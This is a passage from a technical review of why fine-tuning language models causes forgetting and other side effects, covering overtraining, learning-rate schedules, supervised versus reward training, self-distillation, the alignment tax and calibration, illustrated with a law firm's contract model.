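If the trainer fits only the head, v becomes 20/3, and the network also gives the right answer for x₂, although the training data contained no examples of it. If the trainer fine-tunes the whole network in very small steps, the coefficient of x₁ grows from 3 to 5 while v grows from 0 to 4, which gives the correct answer for x₁, 5 × 4 = 20. The coefficient of x₂ stays at 3 because there were no examples to change it. The head is now fitted to the larger coefficient of x₁, so for x₂ the network computes 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 20.

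Stopping early would not have helped, because v was even smaller earlier in training and the answer for x₂ was even further from 20. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that fine-tuning simple linear networks produces this distortion however small the steps are. They also proved that, if the pretrained features are good enough, the fine-tuned network does not match a well-fitted head on unfamiliar inputs at any point in training.

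Their experiments with real images mostly agreed. On new images similar to the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and training the head alone averaged 82.9%. On ten sets of less similar images, such as photographs for a model fine-tuned on sketches, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the head alone 66.2%. Even when they used the less similar images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the head alone. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model did best on both kinds of image, averaging 85.7% and 68.9%.

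This result applies less directly to a chat model. In the theory, the harm comes from starting with a random or empty output layer, and it shrinks as that initial layer gets closer to the right one. A firm that fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps the existing output layer. Something similar could still happen inside the network, though the image experiments don't test this. Later layers could adapt to features that have changed for English contracts and then handle unchanged Spanish features less well.

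### Catastrophic overtraining

French describes early experiments in which catastrophic interference disappeared once researchers had first trained a network on a random sample from the same, highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network already knew, so learning them required little change. One might therefore expect longer pretraining to make a model more robust. Developers now pretrain language models on far more text than before. Llama 3 8B saw about 1,900 tokens per weight, while a common estimate of the most efficient amount is 20.

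Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that pretraining a model on more text can make it perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They took checkpoints from different stages in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the same instruction data, using the learning rate that worked best for that checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning it was worse, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, its performance fell to that of a model pretrained on half as much text.

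When the same checkpoints were trained to interpret images, longer pretraining kept improving the image scores, while some of the general language scores fell. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no catastrophic overtraining. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have reached the point where the problem begins.

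They attribute the effect to what they call progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. To test this, they pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise impaired its predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also impaired these predictions more in models that had trained longer.

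A model pretrained for longer is more sensitive to fine-tuning, but it also starts out better, so it can lose more and still finish ahead. Catastrophic overtraining begins when the extra damage exceeds the extra benefit from pretraining. This happened sooner with more noise or a higher learning rate during fine-tuning, and choosing the best rate for each new task did not always prevent it. In tests on 30-million-weight models, predictions of web text eventually worsened for four of six tasks, and performance on the new task worsened for two.

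Springer and colleagues also give a mathematical account, based on simple linear networks that learn features one at a time, starting with the strongest. If the right strength of a feature for the old task is 1, a network that has not yet learned it has a strength of 0 and an error of (1 − 0)² = 1. Further pretraining removes that error by raising the strength to 1. If a new task then requires a strength of 3, fine-tuning can change the feature only in the longer-trained network, because in these networks a feature at zero stays at zero. The longer-trained network moves to 3 and its old-task error rises to (3 − 1)² = 4, while the other network's error stays at 1. The extra pretraining therefore leaves the network worse at the old task after fine-tuning. Penalising large changes during fine-tuning can delay this effect, but makes the network somewhat worse at the new task.

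### The role of the pretraining learning rate

Springer and colleagues pointed out that the OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one training run, during which the learning rate was falling. The later checkpoints had seen more text but had also been training in smaller steps, which complicates the comparison. In their reply of April 2026, Rofin and colleagues argue that models become fragile because of the falling learning rate, rather than the amount of text alone.

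Their explanation relies on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Consider a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharply curved valleys. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the base model's scores, but it also lets the model settle in a sharper valley, where a later change to the weights does more damage. The optimisers used for language models adjust their steps in more complicated ways, so the limit of 2/η may not hold exactly for them.

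The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end, which made it possible to separate the effect of the rate from that of the amount of text. In both models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it began to fall. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different stages and found that forgetting jumped at the same point. If the amount of text were the only cause, forgetting should have risen steadily. However, developers often change the training data in this final phase as well, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence linking the falling rate to sharpness is correlational.

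Stronger causal evidence comes from Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, who pretrained otherwise similar models with and without a final reduction in the rate. They compared each model that kept a constant rate with the best of those whose rate had fallen:

| Model | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
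|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

Models trained with a falling learning rate ended up in regions two to three times as sharp. The gains after SFT are small, and the tests mix new chat skills with older knowledge, so they don't measure forgetting alone. But Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning rate for every model, so a poorly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the reversal.

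The amount of text still matters. In the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, every small model finished pretraining at a learning rate of zero, but those trained on more text were more fragile. Watts and colleagues found the same in 60-million-weight models pretrained on 12 to 192 billion tokens, even when they compared the best results from a wide range of fine-tuning rates. They reduced the damage by using a higher peak rate in pretraining or by shortening the period in which the rate fell. Most likely, more pretraining makes a model more sensitive, and the learning-rate schedule strongly affects how much. So catastrophic overtraining seems to be real in small models, but it is not an inevitable result of using more text. None of these studies has shown that it makes the finished version of a much larger model worse.

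Sharpness doesn't explain all of the damage either. When the weights changed a lot, Springer and colleagues measured losses well above what the curvature predicted, while Watts and colleagues usually measured losses below the prediction. The two groups used different fine-tuning data, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, the curvature formula was accurate for small changes but much less accurate for large ones.

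Developers can also aim for a flatter valley directly. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which at each step computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They applied the method to OLMo-2-1B for only the last 50 billion tokens of training, after an initial 4 trillion. The resulting model scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, slightly below the 43.2 of a version trained in the usual way. But after fine-tuning on three sets of mathematics or instruction data, it forgot 22% to 35% less than the usual version. It showed no improvement on a fourth set, about music.

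The flatter model also lost 40% less when the researchers compressed it by storing each weight in 4 bits. A sharp valley can therefore be a problem even for someone who never fine-tunes but runs a compressed copy of the checkpoint. The law firm can't control how its parent model was pretrained, but it can give two or three candidates a short trial run on its contracts, because the one with the best published scores may not be the best after fine-tuning.

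## Learning from supplied answers versus the model's own

In the CapTrack experiments, SFT did much more damage than reward training. One likely reason is that SFT is usually off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it didn't write and may consider very improbable. In reward training, it learns from its own answers. The law firm's annotated contracts are supplied answers, so it matters to the firm whether the source of the answers causes forgetting or is only correlated with it.

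### One prompt with several correct answers

In both methods, a training step makes an answer y to a prompt x more or less probable. The steps differ in where y comes from and how much weight it gets:

SFT step: ∇ log P(y | x), with y from the training data

Reward-training step: A(x, y) × ∇ log P(y | x), with y sampled from the current model

Here ∇ log P(y | x) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of y. The advantage A compares the reward for y with the average reward for the model's answers to the same prompt. A worse-than-average answer has a negative advantage, so the step makes it less probable.

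Suppose a tenant asks the firm's assistant whether she can end her lease early, and the lease allows it after twelve months. The parent model gives one of four answers. A is "Yes, after twelve months", B is "Yes, but not in the first year", C says the same in the firm's house style, and D is "No". The model assigns each answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The table shows how a single training step changes each score if the lawyers supply C as the answer, and how reward training changes it on average if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0.

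| Answer | Parent's probability | Push from SFT on C | Average push from reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.125 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.050 |
| C (correct, house style) | 0.05 | +0.95 | +0.0125 |
| D (wrong) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.1875 |

SFT pushes A down twice as hard as D, although A is correct, because its loss counts every answer except the supplied one as wrong. It pushes C up strongly because the parent gave C a low probability. Reward training lowers only the wrong answer. Each number in its column is the answer's probability times its advantage. The advantage is 0.25 for a correct answer and −0.75 for a wrong one because the parent is right 75% of the time.

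If SFT continues until C has a probability of 0.99, the KL divergence from the parent, weighted by the parent's probabilities, reaches about 4.2. If reward training continues until 99% of answers are correct, the divergence is only about 0.7, and A, B and C end with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.02. The smallest divergence possible at that accuracy is 0.6, which would require A, B and C to keep their original proportions. Reward training ends slightly above this minimum because it strengthens the most common correct answer most, which narrows the model's outputs and has its own drawbacks.

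However, only SFT has taught the model the house style. The firm could reward style as well as correctness, but training could reinforce C only when the model produced it, which at first happens once in 20 attempts. If the model never produced C, reward training could not teach it. Supplied answers can move a model further from its parent partly because they can contain text the parent would not have produced.

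### Distance from the parent model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this distance explains forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Reward training used a simple reward for success and no KL penalty.

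Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions with different settings, over overlapping ranges of learning rates, because a comparison of single runs might reverse at a different learning rate. For each method, they drew a curve showing the best general score, averaged over six benchmarks, at each level of accuracy on the new task. The curve stayed nearly flat for reward training but fell for SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in the general score. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept more of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. When the chemistry SFT runs were repeated with 7-billion and 14-billion-weight models, the models started with higher general scores but showed the same trade-off.

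To look for the cause, they built a much smaller problem called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so a picture of a 4 has five correct labels. They first trained the network on both this task and recognising items of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT version used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reward training accepted any correct label.

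Across hundreds of runs, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the digits. A quadratic curve fitted to the results had an R² of 0.96, so it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. SFT and reward training fell on the same curve, as did two versions of SFT with different labels. Changes in the network's weights and internal activations predicted forgetting much less well. For the weights, R² was between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on the measure. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. If this relationship held generally, the firm could estimate the damage to every other ability using only its contract prompts.

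Another experiment with the digits comes closer than the correlation to showing that distance causes forgetting. The researchers calculated which correct labels would move the network least and used those for SFT. For each picture, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the wrong labels and scaled up the rest. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after reward training. SFT on labels from a reward-trained network matched reward training. So at least in this small problem, the choice of labels mattered more than the algorithm.

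They also compared four training methods on the chemistry task to find out which part of reward training protects the model. One method sampled answers from the current model and trained only on the correct ones, and it forgot about as little as full reward training. Another learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and it behaved like SFT. Sampling from the current model therefore seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

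Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reward training reaches the fully correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, and reward training overshot the minimum even in the lease example. Reward training also changed the language models' internal representations less. When two fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on the new task, the structure of the reward-trained model's representations had a similarity of 0.94 to the parent's, on a scale where 1 means no change, compared with 0.56 for the SFT model. The researchers measured this on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, so the difference isn't just a matter of answer format.

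### When a model's own answers go stale

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reward training forgets less, but their results cast doubt on KL divergence as a general predictor. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

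| Training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reward training: gain on task | Reward training: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement. SFT taught instruction following better than reward training did, but it weakened the model's earlier abilities much more. On a test of ordinary conversation, the parent's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons. After SFT on Countdown the figure was zero, and after reward training it was 42.0%. SFT may have hidden the model's conversational ability rather than erased it, because a model that treats every prompt as a number puzzle would score zero whatever else it still knew.

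Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line, compared with 0.71 for the curve in *RL's Razor*. The two R² values are not quite comparable, because pooling tasks could weaken the correlation even if it were strong within each one. In the two smaller models, KL divergence was at least 17 times larger on Countdown than on general knowledge for every method. But even within a task, higher KL divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge from a larger model's answers, its KL divergence from the original model was higher than when it learned from its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3), yet it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

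The loss of 34.6 points is also surprising because the training answers came from the model itself. Before training, the researchers had sampled five answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. In the digit experiment, SFT on the original network's own correct labels gave the best result, but in the language model the same approach caused severe forgetting. The number of possible answers may explain the difference. A picture of a digit has only ten possible labels, so samples can represent the network's output probabilities well. Five samples cover a tiny fraction of what a language model might write, and repeated training on them probably pushes the model towards those exact wordings.

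Once training has changed the model, its old answers are also no longer typical of what it would write. When Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the two Qwen models they tested matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes less compute than reward training, which samples new answers at every step. SFT on answers collected during a reward-training run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

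Experiments ruled out some other explanations. Removing the KL penalty from reward training made little difference except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that had no advantage calculation learned less but usually still forgot little.

One explanation for why sampling helps treats the model's output distribution as having two peaks, one for what the model already does and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples only from the new peak, so fitting them draws probability away from the old one. On-policy training samples from both peaks and can move the new one into place while leaving the old one nearly unchanged. In a simulation, SFT reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while on-policy training largely preserved it. But when the new peak started further from its target, on-policy training also caused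 some forgetting, and when the model started with only one peak, SFT caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training. The argument therefore depends on the model already having some version of the new skill, which is plausible for contract comments but less so for an unfamiliar language.

### Changes outside the training task

*RL's Razor* measures how far a model moves on the new task, but users care about what happens elsewhere. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, measured both. In October 2026 they reported experiments in which they trained five Qwen base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on five sets of mathematics problems and seven other benchmarks. They give these overall changes for four of the models, in percentage points:

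| Base model | SFT: mathematics | SFT: elsewhere | Reward training: mathematics | Reward training: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.4 | −1.0 | +5.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.8 | −4.5 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +14.9 | −2.9 | +10.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.0 | −2.8 | +14.1 | +0.8 |

SFT taught the three larger models more mathematics than reward training did, so part of its damage to other abilities may come from learning more. On Qwen3-8B, SFT scored about two points higher than reward training in mathematics but more than three and a half points lower elsewhere. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times that of reward training, so the table compares two usual recipes and does not isolate the effect of where the answers came from. Well-tuned SFT can cause much less forgetting.

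A further experiment removes part of this difficulty. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and at each step a fixed teacher model computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Xu and colleagues trained two students from the Qwen3-8B base model at the same learning rate, each on answers it had written itself. One student's teacher was the SFT model from the table, and the other's was the reward-trained model. The student with the SFT teacher gained 13.0 points in mathematics and lost 4.1 elsewhere, more than its teacher had lost. The student with the reward-trained teacher gained 14.2 in mathematics and lost nothing elsewhere. A model can therefore learn from its own answers and still forget a great deal if its teacher has already drifted.

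The SFT teachers passed on a useless pattern from their training data: opening answers with words such as "Okay" and "Alright". When Xu and colleagues ignored the teacher's feedback on the first token of each answer, the students' mathematics scores rose by an average of 3.4 points.

To measure how far each model had moved, they used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives the same value whichever model comes first. They calculated it separately for mathematics and for the other benchmarks. Changes outside mathematics followed forgetting more consistently than changes within it. They also defined a ratio:

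ρ = change outside the task / change on the task

A low ρ means that training has mostly changed the model's behaviour on the task itself. Three versions of Qwen3-8B show how the measures can disagree, with divergence in hundredths of a nat, the unit that comes with natural logarithms:

| Training | Change on mathematics | Change elsewhere | ρ | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.92 | 2.95 | 0.43 | −2.83 |
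| Reward training | 3.46 | 0.23 | 0.07 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from the Qwen3-14B base model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | −1.05 |

The distilled model changed the least of the three on mathematics, yet it forgot more than the reward-trained model. Ranking the models by how much they changed outside mathematics gives the correct order of forgetting. Ranking them by the ratio of the two changes does not, because it makes the distilled model look worse than the SFT model, which forgot more. The ratio measures how well training was targeted, but the damage depends on the total change outside the task.

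This measure's correlation with forgetting is less surprising, because Xu and colleagues calculated it on the same benchmarks they used to test for forgetting. The user also has to know which abilities to check, but needs only prompts and access to both models' probabilities, not correct answers. The law firm could run the parent and the fine-tuned model on a few hundred Spanish questions and see how far their predictions differ before paying anyone to mark the answers.

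### Self-distillation

Reward training needs a way to score answers automatically, and the firm has none for a lawyer's comment. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a method that works from supplied answers but trains the model on its own. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It relies on the fact that a model can often do a task well when the prompt contains a good example. For each clause in the firm's archive, it would work like this:

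1. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the clause and writes a comment.
2. The teacher, a second copy of the model, sees the clause and the lawyer's comment, with a request to answer in its own way.
3. The teacher does not write anything. It reads the student's comment and, at each token, computes which tokens it would have considered likely next.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
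5. The teacher's weights move a small way towards the student's, and the process repeats with the next clause.

The loss for a student's answer y to a prompt x, with a demonstration c, is the sum over its tokens of

KL(student's probabilities given x and y so far ‖ teacher's probabilities given x, c and y so far)

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by reversing the direction of the KL divergence. Either way, the lawyer's comment influences the student only through the teacher. If the teacher would express the same point in words the parent already tends to use, the student does not have to copy the lawyer's wording.

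They first checked that the teacher was accurate and close to the parent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for all of them with one. The teacher's KL divergence from the parent was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. They then trained the model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions. With SDFT, it learned each task better than with SFT and had no significant loss of general ability. When one model learned the three tasks in turn, it kept the earlier skills under SDFT and quickly lost them under SFT.

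The method also helped with new facts. After training on material about natural disasters that happened in 2025, the SFT model answered 80% of direct questions fully correctly and the SDFT model 89%. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed international aid, the SFT model scored 80% and the SDFT model 98%.

SDFT was particularly useful for a reasoning model when the fine-tuning data contained only final answers. SFT on medical data of this kind lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the response length, because the teacher still reasoned as the original model did.

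Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Learning without Overwriting*. They model reasoning as a walk through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few essential. SFT adjusts the probabilities at every step on the supplied path, including routine steps that other tasks also use. Self-distillation with hints about only the essential steps does not change the routine ones. They prove that both methods can learn a single task, but that SFT can forget earlier tasks that self-distillation retains. This result assumes that tasks compete only over routine steps. The hints are also sparser than the complete demonstrations in SDFT, where the teacher may well pass on preferences about routine wording too.

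### The limits of self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues reported several limits of SDFT. A model with 3 billion weights was too poor at learning from examples in its prompt to make a good teacher, and it learned chemistry less well with SDFT than with SFT. SDFT beat SFT by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. Student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. SDFT also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first, since that requires a large change in how the model writes.

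In *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), whose teacher sees feedback or a correct solution rather than a prepared demonstration. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another, and compared SDPO with reward training. SDPO learned much faster at first, reaching 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7% for reward training. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model. Reward training finished above the original model in every category. When the SDPO teacher followed the student more quickly, scores fell close to zero in the third stage.

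Both methods trained on the model's own answers, so on-policy data cannot have been enough to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the information the teacher is given. In the lease example, a reward for correctness accepts A, B and C equally, but a teacher that has just read C will tend to favour it, and the student will learn that preference at every token. They prove that a student that fully learns such a teacher's preferences moves at least as far from its parent, in KL divergence, as the same success rate requires, and usually further. If the teacher is then updated to follow the student, it can absorb the student's new habits and reinforce them. Keeping the teacher fixed between occasional updates reduced this problem in single-task training, raising one average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

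This was not a direct test of SDFT, and results depend heavily on the details of the method. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, September 2026) reports 1,200 training runs on a Qwen and a Ministral model. The runs varied who wrote the answers, how quickly the teacher followed the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. Having the teacher follow the student usually helped up to a certain speed and did harm beyond it. That speed depended on the task and the model, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the teacher should follow the student at all.

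Two of the tasks contradicted what the models already knew. In one, the model had to do arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 equals 10, without being told the base. On such tasks, the student typically gained about eight points more from the teacher's answers than from its own, and the effect on general abilities differed by less than a point. A student's own answers stay close to its old behaviour, which is a drawback when that behaviour has to change. A firm whose house rules reverse a common legal convention could run into this problem.

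Zuin and colleagues also compared self-distillation with SFT at a range of learning rates. For the same amount learned, self-distillation kept more general ability than SFT in 17 of 20 comparisons on Qwen and 14 of 20 on Ministral. But SFT could still reach the best performance on the new task in eight of the ten combinations of model and task, with a loss of 3 to 21 points of general ability.

Zhu, An and colleagues got worse results from SDFT in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026). They trained four models on tool use and three sets of science questions. Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 48.0% on these tasks before training, 70.5% after SFT and 41.4% after SDFT. Its general abilities were intact after SDFT on tool use, but its tool-use score fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. SDFT also cut the instruction-following score of the Qwen3-8B base model from 40.8% to 17.1%,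 whereas SFT cut it to 33.1%. Zhu and colleagues were using SDFT as a comparison for their own method, and a model that gets worse at its training task may have had unsuitable settings. Still, without a trial, the firm could not assume that SDFT would work on its chosen model.

Their own method, gold-conditioned distillation, uses supplied answers again. The student follows the lawyer's comment token by token, as in SFT, but its target at each token is the set of probabilities from a teacher that has seen the whole comment. Other reasonable words can therefore keep some of their probability. Llama trained this way averaged 71.1% on the new tasks. Its general score was 66.0 before training and fell to 64.8 after training on tool use, compared with 64.0 after SFT. The method thus avoided some of the forgetting, and the model didn't have to write answers during training, which is the slowest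 part of SDFT.

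## What preference tuning and reward training cost

In most comparisons so far, including CapTrack's, preference tuning and reward training did less damage than SFT. They still do some, and anyone who downloads a chat model gets it too, because the maker has already done this training. Lower benchmark scores are the easiest drawback to notice, but a tuned model may also be too sure of its answers or give much the same answer every time.

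### The alignment tax

Researchers call a model aligned if it does what its users intend, and the alignment tax is whatever ability it loses in becoming aligned. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised this concern early. In its experiments, small models wrote worse Python code when a prompt cast them as a helpful assistant, while models with 13 and 52 billion weights wrote noticeably better code with the prompt. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models hadn't forgotten how to code, but the conversational format may have confused them.

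Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured a tax that did come from training. They made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written and then applying RLHF, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But PPO on its own lowered several benchmark scores, and the researchers won back much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a version they called PPO-ptx. These are scores for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

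| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that call for counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (judging whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

PPO-ptx maximises

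average of [reward − β × log(P_new(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log P_new(pretraining text)

The first average runs over the model's own answers y to customers' prompts x, and its second term is the KL penalty. The last term is the pretraining objective, so it favours weights that still predict ordinary web text well. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

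A stronger KL penalty was not a substitute. Raising its coefficient, β, to 100 times the usual value on a model with 1.3 billion weights significantly lowered the reward, and the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained. The penalty only measures how much the model has changed on the training prompts, over 96% of which were in English. Xu and colleagues found in their mathematics experiments that forgetting depends more on how much a model changes on other inputs.

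The remedy was also less complete than the table suggests. Without examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO and was still only 15.2 under PPO-ptx. A separate model given only SFT scored 15.8, so most of this loss probably came from imitating the contractors' answers, before any reinforcement learning.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect of RLHF on benchmark scores depended on model size. They trained models at Anthropic with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. RLHF lowered the small models' average score on seven benchmarks. The two largest models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored about the same as before when it contained some. However, the human feedback was on answers from 52-billion-weight models, so it may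 have suited large models better.

Most of those seven benchmarks were multiple-choice, whereas InstructGPT's scores fell most on tasks where it had to write the answer. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which also requires the model to write the answer. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports a negligible loss of performance for DeepMind's Sparrow on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and none on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But reinforcement learning made Sparrow less likely to answer "I don't know". On a set of questions that could not be answered from the accompanying text, its accuracy fell from 87% to 65%.

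OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score of 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, with scores rising on some exams and falling on others. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining. However, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers became less reliable after RLHF.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose the law firm's assistant labels 100 clauses as valid or void and gives each label a probability of 0.9. If about 90 labels are right, it is calibrated, and if only 70 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration matters if the firm sends a clause to a lawyer only when the probability is below 0.8. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it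 was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

The base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated, but according to OpenAI, post-training significantly reduced its calibration. A small calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of clauses, of which 70% are valid and 30% void. Under the pretraining loss, giving "valid" a probability of 0.7 produces an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible, while giving it 0.99 produces 1.39. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer. A model that answers "valid" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always answers "valid" gets 0.70. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of "valid" towards 1, even though that answer is still wrong 30% of the time.

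*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation with three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the SFT version, whose losses both favour accurate probabilities, were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. However, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning at the SFT stage damaged calibration significantly and RLHF added little further harm. The two studies used different training data, and which stage does the damage probably depends on the training recipe.

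Base models are not calibrated in every situation either. In the Mistral paper's wider tests, base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering.

The problem persists in 2026. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers damage calibration because they do not measure it. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains.

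A user can often correct overconfidence without changing any weights. Software divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a number called the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. With a temperature of 2.5, probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 become about 0.78 and 0.22. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that adjusting the temperature largely repaired an RLHF model's calibration on several tests, but that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage this cannot undo. The firm would need access to the model's probabilities, and a few hundred clauses with known answers for choosing the temperature. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning aimed at calibration worked better, but this requires access to the weights.

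Adjusting the temperature does not help with every kind of unreliability. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that the chat version of Llama 2 changed its answers more than the base model did when a question was reworded.

### When both answers in a pair lose probability

Preference tuning can also weaken skills that its reward does not measure. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that Vicuna chat models became worse at a large collection of other language tasks after PPO training. The loss was smaller when the reward accounted for the type of question. A reward that favours long answers to everything, for instance, will train a model to write a paragraph when the user wanted a yes or no.

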